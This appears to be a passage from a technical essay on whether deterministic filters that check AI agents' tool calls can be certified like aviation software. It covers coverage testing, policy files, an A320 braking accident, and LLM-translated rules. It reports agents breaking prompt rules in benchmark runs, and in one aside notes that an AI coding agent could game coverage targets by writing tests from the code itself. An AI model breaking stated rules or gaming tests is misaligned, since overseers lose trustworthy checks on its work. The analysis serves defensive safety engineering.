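Consistency and accuracy differed most clearly when the models checked names against a watchlist. Repeated runs agreed on every item, but about 1.7% of the answers were wrong. When the models extracted fixed fields from fund documents, every answer was correct, but repeated runs agreed exactly on only 99.3% of items. The thresholds are one practitioner's judgement, and three repeats can miss rare variation. The study tested language models rather than filters, but a filter could also give the same wrong answer every time.

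Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested this more directly, giving 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law to their own filter and to two policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. All three matched the consensus of two human annotators on 80% of the cases. Each made 30 errors, all of which sent a permitted action to human review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the annotators on 97%. The policy was deliberately cautious and none of the systems allowed anything it shouldn't have, so this doesn't mean that language models make better filters in general. But the deterministic systems were less accurate here because of their rules, and running them again would produce the same 30 errors.

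### The filter repeats, the agent may not

The filter's reproducibility also doesn't extend to the agent. Suppose a customer with insurance says that her father is in hospital, and the filter relies on the agent to classify the reason. On one run the agent might record a health reason, and the filter would allow the cancellation. On the next it might record a family matter, and the filter would block it. The filter has received different arguments and decided correctly on each. For the customer, the chance of a refund is:

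$$P(\text{refund}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{agent proposes } c) \times g(c)$$

Here c is a possible call, and g(c) is 1 if the filter allows it and 0 if not. If the agent chose "health" in nine runs out of ten, one in ten customers with the same story would get no refund, even though the filter always made the same decision for the same call.

Suzuki's measurements suggest that such variation is common. He sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two services) five times a day on two days. Every deployment varied its output on at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict, such as "Satisfied". One Google model gave the same verdicts throughout each day but changed one or two of them overnight, so a one-day test would have missed the change. These were document assessments, and an agent with several steps has more opportunities to diverge. The size of the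 problem also depends on the model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared nine models and found a 5.8-fold spread in how deterministic they were.

Language models can be reproducible, however. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B on his own server, with software that stops one request from affecting the calculation for another, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical to the last byte. When that feature was off and eight senders made requests at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. Moving his full document-checking system to a different model of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts, so the recorded version would have to include the hardware. Nobody outside his company has reproduced the system yet. If the result holds, a suitably hosted language-model judge could satisfy premise 1, just as a rule-based filter can.

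Most operators who rent their models can't control these conditions, so they have to store what the agent did. Faramesh leaves the agent's reasoning out of its replays, and *The Log is the Agent* records each model response and reuses it instead of calling the model again. An airline with such a log could determine which cancellation the agent proposed and why the filter allowed it, but it would need many new runs to estimate how often the agent would propose it again.

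## Structural coverage and what it shows about a filter

Premise 2 of the argument for certification is that engineers can test the filter to full structural coverage. This is true of a small filter written directly in code, and it takes fairly little work. But full coverage only shows that the tests reached everything in the code. The filter could still apply the wrong time limit or lack a rule that it needs. If its rules are in a separate file, the coverage figure may not include them.

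### What each measure counts

In coverage measures, a condition is a single true-or-false question, such as whether the flight is business class. A decision is the whole expression that combines the conditions, such as the airline's rule for allowing a cancellation. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out the main measures and the aviation levels that require them. The tutorial covers DO-178B, but the levels are the same in DO-178C.

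| Measure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for the cancellation rule | Levels that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | 2 | A, B |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | 7 | A |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | 64 | None |

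The test counts are for a rule written as one line of code. Any single test then achieves statement coverage, because the whole rule is one statement. Hayhurst and colleagues quote a textbook's description of this measure as "so weak that it is generally considered useless". Decision coverage needs one allowed call and one blocked call. An allowed business-class cancellation and a refused economy one would be enough, even if the programmer had forgotten to include the insurance condition.

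Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires, for each condition in a decision, a pair of tests in which changing that condition changes the decision. This generally takes at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. A few decisions in aircraft software have 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while 37 tests would take less than a second. Most decisions are much simpler. Hayhurst and colleagues print a count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five aircraft systems, of which 81% had one condition and only 1.5% had more than five. The airline's rule has six, so it would be among the more complicated.

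In other industries, IEC 61508 highly recommends MC/DC at SIL 4, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D. NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for all safety-critical software components, and a project that falls short needs an approved waiver that states the reasons.

### What coverage is for

Under DO-178C, testers measure coverage only after they have checked that every requirement has tests. If the tests don't run some of the code, the team has to find out why. The tests may be inadequate, a requirement may be missing, the code may be dead (no input can reach it), or it may be there for a different configuration of the product.

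Suppose the cancellation filter contains a branch that allows any cancellation by airline staff. No requirement mentions staff, so no test reaches the branch, and the coverage report lists it. The team should then ask the airline whether it wants this exception, and either delete the branch or write a requirement and a test for it. The tempting shortcut is to read the code, write a test with a staff member, see that the filter allows the call, and record "allow" as the expected result. That brings coverage to 100% without anyone having asked whether the exception is right. DO-178C does not accept such tests, because the expected answer comes from the code itself. (An AI coding agent that somebody has told to reach 100% coverage could easily take the same shortcut.)

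Chilenski, a Boeing engineer, wrote *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)* (2001) for the FAA. He sees structural coverage mainly as a check on the development process, and says that finding errors isn't its primary purpose. In his experience, gaps in coverage most often arose because a designer or programmer had made a decision without documenting it.

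*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) describes an error in the software that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite. An early version of the code stored the state of the solar panels as 0 or 1. The developers later switched to four bits, one for each panel, but part of the code still checked whether the value was exactly 1. When all the panels were open, the value wasn't 1, so the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia. Ordinary tests missed the error because the right and wrong figures were similar. The coverage analysis exposed it because no test had ever made that check succeed.

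They also found code that the specification didn't describe, such as a check for implausible voltages. Coverage can therefore reveal a missing requirement, but only if the programmer has implemented the behaviour anyway.

### Seven tests for the cancellation rule

The airline's rule from earlier has six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways:

$$\text{allow} = \neg F \wedge \big(H \vee C \vee B \vee (I \wedge R)\big)$$

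Seven tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Flown (F) | Under 24 hours (H) | Airline cancelled (C) | Business class (B) | Insured (I) | Covered reason (R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Block |
| 2 | No | **Yes** | No | No | Yes | No | Allow |
| 3 | No | No | **Yes** | No | Yes | No | Allow |
| 4 | No | No | No | **Yes** | Yes | No | Allow |
| 5 | No | No | No | No | Yes | **Yes** | Allow |
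| 6 | No | No | No | No | **No** | Yes | Block |
| 7 | **Yes** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Block |

Test 1 is the customer from the earlier example, who has insurance but wants to cancel because her plans have changed. Test 2 differs only in that she booked recently, and the decision changes from block to allow. These two tests are the independence pair for H, because nothing else could have caused the change. The other pairs are:

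- tests 1 and 3 for C;
- tests 1 and 4 for B;
- tests 1 and 5 for R;
- tests 5 and 6 for I;
- tests 2 and 7 for F.

If one of the combinations in a minimal set like this can't occur, a condition may lose its only pair, and the set no longer achieves full MC/DC, as Lee and Nam (2025) point out in *EQ-Robin*. Test 6, for example, needs a covered reason without any insurance, which would be impossible if the programmer defined R as "the customer's insurance covers this reason". Checking I separately would then be redundant, and the team could either delete that check or redefine R as "the reason is health or weather". In easier cases, the team can use a different test. If nobody could fly within 24 hours of booking, test 7 could use a business-class ticket instead and form a pair with test 4. Lee and Nam's tool automates this search by rearranging the expression until it finds a minimal set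 that avoids the impossible combinations.

The way the programmer writes the rule also affects how much MC/DC demands. Suppose the code splits the rule into three lines:

$$\text{covered} = I \wedge R$$
$$\text{exception} = H \vee C \vee B \vee \text{covered}$$
$$\text{allow} = \neg F \wedge \text{exception}$$

Each line now counts as a separate decision, and five tests are enough. Tests 1 and 5 can stay. In each of the other three, the customer has already flown a segment and meets one exception: a recent booking (with a covered reason but no insurance), a flight the airline cancelled, or a business-class ticket. The filter blocks all three because of the flown segment, so the exceptions never affect the final decision. If the programmer had forgotten the business-class exception, all five tests would still pass and give 100% MC/DC, although test 4 from the original seven would fail.

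*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect on four real aircraft systems, each written in two equivalent versions, one with long expressions and one that split them up. Tests generated for the split version found 18% to 99% fewer faults in the long version than tests generated for the long version. The paper warns that developers have an economic incentive to split the code because it makes testing cheaper, and it recommends measuring MC/DC on the long version. An auditor who receives a filter with "100% MC/DC" should therefore check how its developers wrote the rules.

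With only six conditions, the airline could also run all 64 combinations in well under a second. The filter should allow 29 of them and block 35. Somebody would have to work out the right answers from the policy, which would take an afternoon at most. Testing every combination would be a stronger test of the rule's logic than any standard requires.

### Defects that survive full coverage

Mutation testing checks how good a set of tests is. Testers deliberately introduce small faults into the program, producing faulty versions called mutants, and count how many the tests catch. *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018) describes mutation testing as the state of the art for evaluating tests, and notes that even 100% MC/DC does not guarantee the absence of faults.

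The cancellation rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the seven tests use a booking made one hour ago wherever H is true, and one made 72 hours ago wherever it is false:

| Fault in the rule | Do the seven tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| No exception for business class | Yes, test 4 fails |
| Insurance *or* a covered reason is enough | Yes, tests 1 and 6 fail |
| No check for flown segments | Yes, test 7 fails |
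| The limit is 48 hours instead of 24 | No |
| The customer must meet exactly one exception, not at least one | No |

The last fault would block a business-class customer who cancels an hour after booking, because she meets two exceptions. The seven tests miss this fault because none of them combines two exceptions, but running all 64 combinations would catch it.

Chilenski derives a formula for the chance that a set of tests catches a wrong logical expression. If there are n conditions, M different tests, and every possible wrong expression is equally likely, the chance is:

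$$P = 1 - \frac{2^{\,2^n - M} - 1}{2^{\,2^n}} \approx 1 - 2^{-M}$$

For the seven tests, this gives 99.2%. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because programmers don't choose expressions at random. Most possible expressions for six conditions are absurd, and a handful of tests would expose nearly all of them, whereas real mistakes tend to be close to the intended rule. The formula also depends only on the number of tests, so seven arbitrary tests would score the same. Chilenski acknowledges that he couldn't determine whether MC/DC produces better tests than random selection would.

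The formula also excludes errors inside a condition, such as the wrong limit of 48 hours. More realistically, a programmer might read "within the last 24 hours" as "on the same calendar day" and write code that sets H to true if the booking has today's date. A booking from an hour ago will normally pass this check and one from three days ago will fail it, as they should. All seven tests pass, with 100% MC/DC. But the filter blocks a customer who books at 20:00 and cancels at 09:00 the next morning, only 13 hours later. If customers booked evenly throughout the day, the filter would wrongly block half of those who cancelled 12 hours after booking.

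Running all 64 combinations with the same two booking times wouldn't reveal the defect, because H would still be correct in every test. A tester would find it by taking the limit from the requirement and trying values on either side. A booking 23 hours and 59 minutes old should pass, but the faulty filter would block it at almost any time of day. DO-178C's process calls for such tests because they come from the requirement, but MC/DC alone doesn't call for them. Chilenski proposed extending MC/DC to numerical comparisons, but the standard's objectives don't include his extensions.

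Suppose the airline sells a promotional fare that customers may never cancel, and the filter has no rule for it. If the requirements mention the fare and the programmer overlooked it, a test based on the requirement will fail and expose the omission. If nobody wrote the requirement, there will be no test or code for it. The filter will allow a customer to cancel a promotional ticket an hour after booking it, and the requirements, code and tests will all be consistent. Coverage measures can't reveal this defect because they only measure code that exists, and mutation testing can't because it only alters existing rules. To find it, somebody has to compare the requirements with what the airline wants.

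### How many faults MC/DC tests find

The measured results vary widely, and none of the studies here tested filters for AI agents. Chilenski's own experiment had the most favourable results. He introduced faults into single logical expressions with two to five conditions, and minimal MC/DC test sets caught 91% to 95% of the faults on average, depending on the number of conditions and the form of MC/DC.

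Tests of whole systems did much worse. Gay, Staats and colleagues studied seven systems in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*: four from aircraft, a NASA model of a spacecraft docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made up to 250 faulty versions of each system, then compared tests generated automatically to satisfy various coverage measures with the same number of random tests. On the four aircraft systems, the tests generated for MC/DC and two simpler measures found significantly fewer faults than random tests, by up to 40.6%. On the other three systems, they did as well or better but still generally found less than half of the faults when testers checked only the system's outputs.

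A tool generated these tests from the program's structure, which is the practice DO-178C rejects, so the results don't discredit the certification process. Coverage was more useful as a supplement to random testing. A subset of random tests chosen to preserve the full set's coverage sometimes found more faults than the same number of purely random tests, by up to 13.1%.

One reason for the poor results is that a test can run faulty code without the fault affecting anything the tester checks. Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013) report in *Observable modified condition/decision coverage* that this happened often with MC/DC tests. It should be less likely in a filter with one rule, because the rule's result is the filter's decision. It is more likely with many rules. If two rules should both block a test call and one of them is broken, the other still blocks the call and the test passes. Testers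 can reduce this problem by also checking the reason the filter gives, which should identify the rule that applied.

Dupuy and Leveson's satellite study is closer to what a certification team would do, because the developers tested the software's functions first and then added tests to reach full MC/DC. The extra tests found important errors that the functional tests had missed. The developers found one problem only because of MC/DC, and weaker coverage measures could have missed it, although it would have caused no damage. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study covered one program of about 6,000 lines, and Dupuy and Leveson describe it as a single data point.

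Studies of ordinary software disagree about how well coverage predicts the effectiveness of tests. According to the summary in *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025), one team found that branch coverage was among the best predictors of how many mutants a set of tests would catch, and another found that statement coverage was best. A third found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests, so part of the apparent benefit of high coverage seems to come from running more tests.

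A team that has derived its tests from the requirements and then reached 100% MC/DC has probably found most of the mistakes in a small filter's logic, but the evidence doesn't support a specific percentage.

### Rules held as data

So far the rule has been in the filter's code. Many filters instead use a policy engine, whose code contains general routines for reading a rule, comparing values and combining the results with "and" and "or". The engine's developers can test these routines to 100% MC/DC with invented rules, such as rules about parking permits. The airline then loads its cancellation policy. If someone typed 42 hours instead of 24 in the policy, the engine's coverage is still 100% because its code hasn't changed.

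An airline might not even have full coverage for the policy engine. NASA notes that projects often can't achieve full MC/DC for an operating system they bought, and rely on the vendor's certification and testing instead. A general-purpose policy engine raises the same difficulty. NASA still holds the project responsible for the risks of using such a component in a new setting.

In DO-178C's terms, a policy file is parameter data, and it has the same software level as the program that reads it. The team has to show that the file has the right structure, that every value in it is correct, and that the verification has covered every element. It can verify the file separately from the program only if it has already done three things:

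- tested the program with the full range of files that fit the defined structure;
- shown that the program copes with malformed files;
- established that it can verify all the behaviour that a file could cause.

The team also has to be able to manage the file separately in its records. If it can't meet these conditions, it has to verify the file and the program together.

A short table of limits, such as the number of hours allowed for free cancellation, could plausibly meet them. A policy file that combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not" probably couldn't, because it amounts to a program in another language. An authority might therefore reasonably ask for structural coverage of the rules themselves.

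Researchers have developed ways to measure this for access-control policies, which determine who may read or change which data. Much of their work uses XACML, a standard language for such policies. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) lists three coverage measures: the shares of policies, rules and conditions that the engine uses when it evaluates a set of test requests. In the airline's case, rule coverage would show whether any test had involved the insurance rule. Open Policy Agent can similarly report which lines of a policy the tests evaluated. Both are closer to statement coverage than to MC/DC, and neither would expose the 42-hour limit.

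Mutation testing works on policies too. The survey describes research that defined typical faults in access-control policies and ways to introduce them automatically. It also covers Margrave, a tool that takes two policies and generates requests on which their decisions differ. A tester could give it the airline's policy with a 24-hour limit and a mutant with a 42-hour limit, and it should produce a request with a booking age in between, such as 30 hours. Adding that request to the tests, with the answer the airline's written policy requires, would catch the typing error.

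### Patterns

Regular expressions, the patterns that many filters use to recognise text, create a similar gap even when they are in the code. Suppose a filter loops through 22 attack patterns, the number in Aegis, and blocks the call if any pattern matches. The loop contains one decision with one condition, whether the current pattern matches. Testing one call that matches a pattern and one that matches none gives 100% MC/DC, although 21 of the patterns may never have matched anything. If the programmer had written the same 22 checks as one "or" expression, MC/DC would require 23 tests.

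Even with those 23 tests, each pattern would count as a single condition. A pattern can contain alternatives, optional parts and repetitions, which act like branches, but an ordinary coverage tool doesn't count them. For example, one query with DROP in capitals and one harmless query would fully cover the code that applies the capital-letters rule in Yuan and colleagues' sample policy, even if nobody had tested "drop" in lower case.

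Developers often don't test patterns at all. *How Well Are Regular Expressions Tested in the Wild?* (Wang and Stolee, 2018) examined over a thousand open-source Java projects and found that their tests exercised only 17% of their regular expressions, with a median of two test strings per tested expression. The paper also measured coverage more finely by representing each pattern as a diagram of states and counting how many states and transitions the test strings visit. A filter's developers could measure coverage this way, or write tests for each alternative in a pattern, including strings that nearly match but shouldn't match.

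### Qualifying the tools

A coverage figure is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Dupuy and Leveson used three tools on the satellite software. One measured MC/DC as the standard defined it, another used a looser definition, and the third couldn't measure it.

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces work that the standard requires and nobody checks its output. The companion standard DO-330 describes how to qualify it, with five levels of rigour. A coverage tool could let a fault in the filter go unnoticed by reporting code as covered when it isn't, but it can't introduce one, so it needs only the lowest level. This mainly means showing that the tool does what its users rely on it to do. A tool that writes part of the final program could introduce faults, so for Level A software it needs the highest level, which is about as demanding as developing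 Level A software.

A language model can write a filter's rules, as it can with NOMOS and Aegis. If those rules went into a Level A filter unchecked, the team would have to qualify the model as a tool that writes software, and it is hard to see how a model could meet the objectives for such a tool. The model would need no qualification if people treated its rules as an unreviewed draft, compared each one with the policy, and tested it as if a programmer had written it.

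## Whether the rules are complete and can be written down

Premise 3 of the argument for certification is that the filter's rules state everything the filter must prevent. Testing the filter's code cannot establish this, because the premise is about the rules, not the code. Somebody has to know what the rules should contain and then write each one in a form a program can check. A filter can probably enforce most of the rules an organisation has already stated precisely, but nobody has a method for showing that no rule is missing.

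### What verification can't find

Verification compares software with its requirements, so it can't find a missing requirement, such as a rule about the airline's promotional fare. Finding that omission requires validation, which uses knowledge from outside the written requirements, for example from the staff who sell the fare.

Zietsman (2026) argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, a set of requirements is complete when developers can trace everything in the code to a requirement and show evidence for every requirement. This check catches code that nobody asked for and requirements that nobody implemented. It can't catch a requirement that nobody wrote, so it only shows that the documents, code and tests agree with each other.

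Zietsman argues that learned models can't achieve even this limited kind of completeness. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data and weights, so engineers have no detailed design to trace back to a requirement. He adds that a model can give different outputs for the same input, which makes test results hard to interpret. The first reason is stronger, because Suzuki's identical outputs over two days suggest that careful hosting can remove the variation, but his model's weights were no easier to trace. Neither problem affects a rule-based filter, whose developers can link each line of code to a requirement.

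His remedy is to apply aviation's discipline to the documents that govern an agent, such as its system prompt or policy file. Each document should state how someone will check compliance and when the document stops being valid. He takes the second idea from the rules on qualifying tools, which require a user whose working environment changes to show that the old approval still applies. The airline could require a review of its filter whenever it introduced a new fare or gave the agent a new tool. That would probably catch a promotional fare introduced after the rules were written, but not one that the rule writers had overlooked from the start.

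The evidence for Zietsman's wider claims is thin. He used language models to score 34 governance documents on seven principles of his own. Thirty-two fell below his threshold, and none of the 34 stated when it would expire. He acknowledges that it is circular to design a measure and then use it to find a gap, and he has no data linking low scores to failures. The scores also measure which parts a document contains, not whether its rules are right. A policy could have a scope, a reviewer and an expiry date and still omit the fare. He concedes that authors can't specify what they don't yet know, and he relies on later reviews to add what is missing.

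### The braking rules at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the aircraft was serviceable. But for about nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, its software kept two braking devices locked, as its designers had intended.

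The devices were the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the software released them only if certain signs showed that the aircraft was on the ground:

$$\text{spoilers} = S \wedge \big((L \wedge R) \vee (W_L \wedge W_R)\big)$$
$$\text{reversers} = T \wedge L \wedge R$$

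S and T mean that the crew has selected the spoilers and the reversers. L and R mean that the shock absorbers on the left and right main landing gear are compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The two W terms mean that the wheels on each side are turning faster than 72 knots. This rule is a deterministic filter on commands, like the airline's cancellation rule, but the commands came from pilots instead of a language model.

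The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The wind had also shifted and now gave them a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. They banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first. The flight recorder shows what happened next:

| Seconds after the right gear touched | Event | Distance along the 2,800 m runway |
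|---|---|---|
| 0 | The right gear touches the runway | 770 m |
| 4 | The reverser levers are at full | 1,113 m |
| 9 | The left gear compresses and the software releases both devices | 1,525 m |
| 11 | The spoilers are fully out | 1,680 m |
| 14 | The reversers reach full power | 1,900 m |
| 31 | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |

At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, so the left shock absorber didn't compress. The wheel-speed alternative didn't help either. The runway was wet, and the commission thought the tyres had probably been aquaplaning from the start. The crew had no way to override the software.

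The aircraft travelled about 755 metres between the first contact and the release, and the commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. Earlier braking might therefore have prevented the crash. But the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the crew could have abandoned the landing and flown another approach. It listed the braking design as a factor that also affected their actions.

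Structural coverage would not have exposed the problem. Full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the reverser rule requires a test in which the right shock absorber is compressed and the left one isn't, with "block" as the expected result. The same conditions occurred during the landing at Warsaw, and the software blocked the reversers as the rule specified.

The fault was in the requirement. The designers used compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels to tell whether the aircraft was on the ground, but this test fails when a fast aircraft lands on one leg on a wet runway. A looser rule that required only one compressed leg would also have been dangerous, because the reversers could deploy as the aircraft bounced back into the air. The commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override instead.

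Agent filters also rely on stand-ins. Aegis treats certain patterns of text as a sign of an attack, and the cancellation filter treats the reason the agent recorded as a sign that the customer is ill. Either filter can apply its stand-in perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

### Which requirements a filter can enforce

The A320's designers had at least stated their rule precisely. Most tests of agent safety don't get that far, as Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents that call tools, and sorted them by what each one tells the agent to do or avoid:

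| What the benchmark states | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No safety or security requirements | 49 | 61% |
| General goals only | 19 | 24% |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 | 6% |
| Verifiable rules for individual tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

So 85% of the benchmarks stated nothing that anyone could verify. One tells the agent to refuse anything unsafe without defining "unsafe". Another expects the agent to refuse a question about a sales lead in one task and answer a nearly identical question in a different task, so no single rule could satisfy both. The 85% isn't an estimate for agents in use, because benchmarks show what researchers pay attention to, and companies may have better policies.

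All five benchmarks with general rules were for agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service. This makes sense because these agents have only a few tools, which limits what can go wrong. An agent that can run any command on a computer can cause harm in far more ways than anyone could list.

Hong and colleagues then examined three benchmarks in detail: τ²-bench, CAR-bench (an in-car voice assistant) and MedAgentBench (an assistant for medical records). MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they generated one with language models. They split the policies into individual requirements, set aside those that weren't about the agent's behaviour or that its tools made impossible, and judged whether ordinary code could enforce the rest.

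| Benchmark | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93, or 95%. Most of these compare a call's arguments with the database, as the cancellation rule does. Others restrict the format of a call, require the program to ask the user for confirmation, or replace the model's reply with fixed text.

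The other five, all medical, need the filter to track the order of calls or where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this can be necessary. An email may be harmless if its text depends only on a public document, but a leak if the agent has also read a secret file and an untrusted document, even though the tool name is the same in both cases. The paper's filter therefore records which earlier events could have influenced each call, and its rules can refer to that record.

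Code could not enforce the remaining 33 requirements, which were of four kinds:

- how the agent should communicate, such as a medical assistant staying neutral;
- not making things up, such as the airline agent giving only information that came from the user or the tools;
- following a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip;
- common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

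Many of these rules concern what the agent says, and a filter on tool calls has no access to the conversation. The compensation rule does concern a tool, but someone has to decide what counts as asking for compensation. Hong and colleagues suggest that an airline could block the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches the word "compensation". A filter could enforce that rule without error, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the delay". Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this enforceable rule is weaker than the original policy, and they treat the choice as an engineering trade-off.

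The 74% figure is rough because it depends on the researchers' judgement, covers only three benchmarks, and gives a rule about tone the same weight as a rule about drug doses. The researchers consider it a conservative lower bound, since other techniques might enforce more. But it is a percentage of the stated requirements, so it can't show how many requirements were never stated.

### Why the filters scored zero violations

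The third part of the study compared agents with and without filters. The policy was in the agent's prompt in both cases.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without filters | With filters | Tasks completed, without and with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36%, 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59%, 72% |
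| Medical records, typed tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59%, 67% |
| Medical records, general web requests | GPT-5 | 39% | 0% | 64%, 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users, typed tools | GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | Not measured |
| Medical records, manipulative users, general web requests | GPT-5 | 78% | 0% | Not measured |

The zero violation counts with filters on are true by construction, as Hong and colleagues say. In the runs without filters, they counted violations with the same filter code, set to record forbidden calls instead of blocking them. With filters on, the code blocked every call it would have recorded, so the count had to be zero, and the researchers didn't measure it separately.

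If the airline filter had used a limit of 48 hours instead of 24, the detector would have had the same mistake. An agent could have cancelled a ticket 30 hours after booking without a valid exception, and the table would still show 0%. The same would happen if a rule were missing. The 0% therefore means that no call broke the rules as the researchers had coded them.

In the medical test, the researchers coded 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed a medical expert, whom they didn't have. The missing details included appropriate dosage units for different medications, the kind of knowledge a hospital's dose filter would depend on.

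The other columns are more informative. Agents often broke rules in their prompts, although newer models may do so less. Completion rates came from the benchmarks' own scoring, so they don't share the circularity. The rates didn't fall in any of the tests, which suggests the filters seldom stopped agents from finishing legitimate work. Hong and colleagues think the agents used the error messages to find a permitted alternative. Several of the improvements, including both for the airline, were too small to be statistically significant.

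### Rules that a language model translates

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several teams have a language model translate a written policy into rules. The filter that applies these rules is still deterministic, but it repeats any translation mistake, so its accuracy depends on the model's error rate.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried using models to code the medical policy that Hong and colleagues had only partly coded. One model wrote rules in the policy language Cedar, a program checked their syntax and looked for contradictions, and other models judged whether they matched the policy. A model also copied some constraints from Hong and colleagues' code. When the team replayed the 300 ordinary medical runs that had passed the hand-written filters, the new rules blocked 167 of them, or 55.7%.

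Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to broader coverage of the policy, which surely explains some of it. But a block rate doesn't distinguish violations that the first filters missed from permitted calls that the new rules wrongly stop. The new rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a medical record, though none of the 300 tasks was designed to provoke a violation. Either the agents almost always skipped something the policy required, such as confirming the change with the user, or some of the rules were too strict. Someone would have to compare the blocked calls with the written policy to find out.

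Other measurements concern only the form of the rules. In *ActPlane* (2026), a language model turned 607 policies into rules that a compiler accepted, at a cost of about three cents per policy, and only two needed a second attempt. A rule can compile and still misstate the policy, for example by setting a limit of 42 hours instead of 24. Two further models cross-checked the rules for correctness, and people reviewed a random sample of 100.

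In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report that structural tests, which check a rule's form, caught only 9.2% of the errors of meaning they had deliberately put into correct rules for an earlier system. One such error gave a user access to a patient's whole record when the policy allowed only the medical identifier.

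Their new system has three stages:

1. A language model fills in a fixed template for each sentence of the policy, recording who may or may not do what, to which resource, and under what condition.
2. An ordinary program converts the template into rules.
3. A check turns each rule back into English and asks a model whether the original sentence says the same thing.

The researchers compared the output for 714 sentences with the original text, without knowing which system had produced it. The rules were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences, with errors in 31. The back-translation check flagged about 75 sentences for human review. It caught 26 of the 31 errors and missed five, and roughly two out of three flagged sentences were false alarms.

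An error rate of 4.3% per sentence adds up over a whole policy. Suppose a model translated the airline's 42 enforceable requirements at the same rate, with independent errors. The chance that every rule was right would be:

$$\left(1 - \frac{31}{714}\right)^{42} \approx 0.155$$

If reviewers corrected every error the check flagged, five errors in 714 would remain, and the chance would rise to about 74%. This is only an illustration, because the airline's policy might be easier or harder to translate than these sentences. But it suggests that even a good translation needs a person to compare every rule with the policy, including rules no check has flagged.

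Translation can also fail because the target language is too limited. The policy engine that Habib and colleagues used can't express conditions, so their system keeps a condition such as "after registration closes" only as a comment, which the engine ignores. The airline would then allow cancellations at any time. In a stricter mode, the system leaves out any permission that has a condition, so the engine refuses those requests, including any cancellation that depends on a condition.

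Results on laws and governance standards are much worse. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used a system to translate parts of four documents into rules, then compared these with rules that people had written. For Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, the system produced a rule for only 55% of the passages in which people had found one, compared with 71% to 76% for the other three documents. The contents of the rules, such as their conditions and exceptions, had an average similarity of between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

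Differences in wording may explain part of that low score, and even the human annotators disagreed fairly often about some details. The models in the comparison were also small, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the system repeatedly made errors that matter to a filter. It dropped or softened qualifiers, mishandled exceptions within exceptions, and confused "may", "should" and "shall". It also classified only a third of the distinct rules it had extracted from the EU AI Act as testable.

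Formal guarantees for filters generally apply only after the rules have been written. Palumbo and colleagues prove properties of their enforcement system on the assumption that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended, so their guarantee doesn't rule out unsafe actions that the policy permits.

### Looking for missing rules

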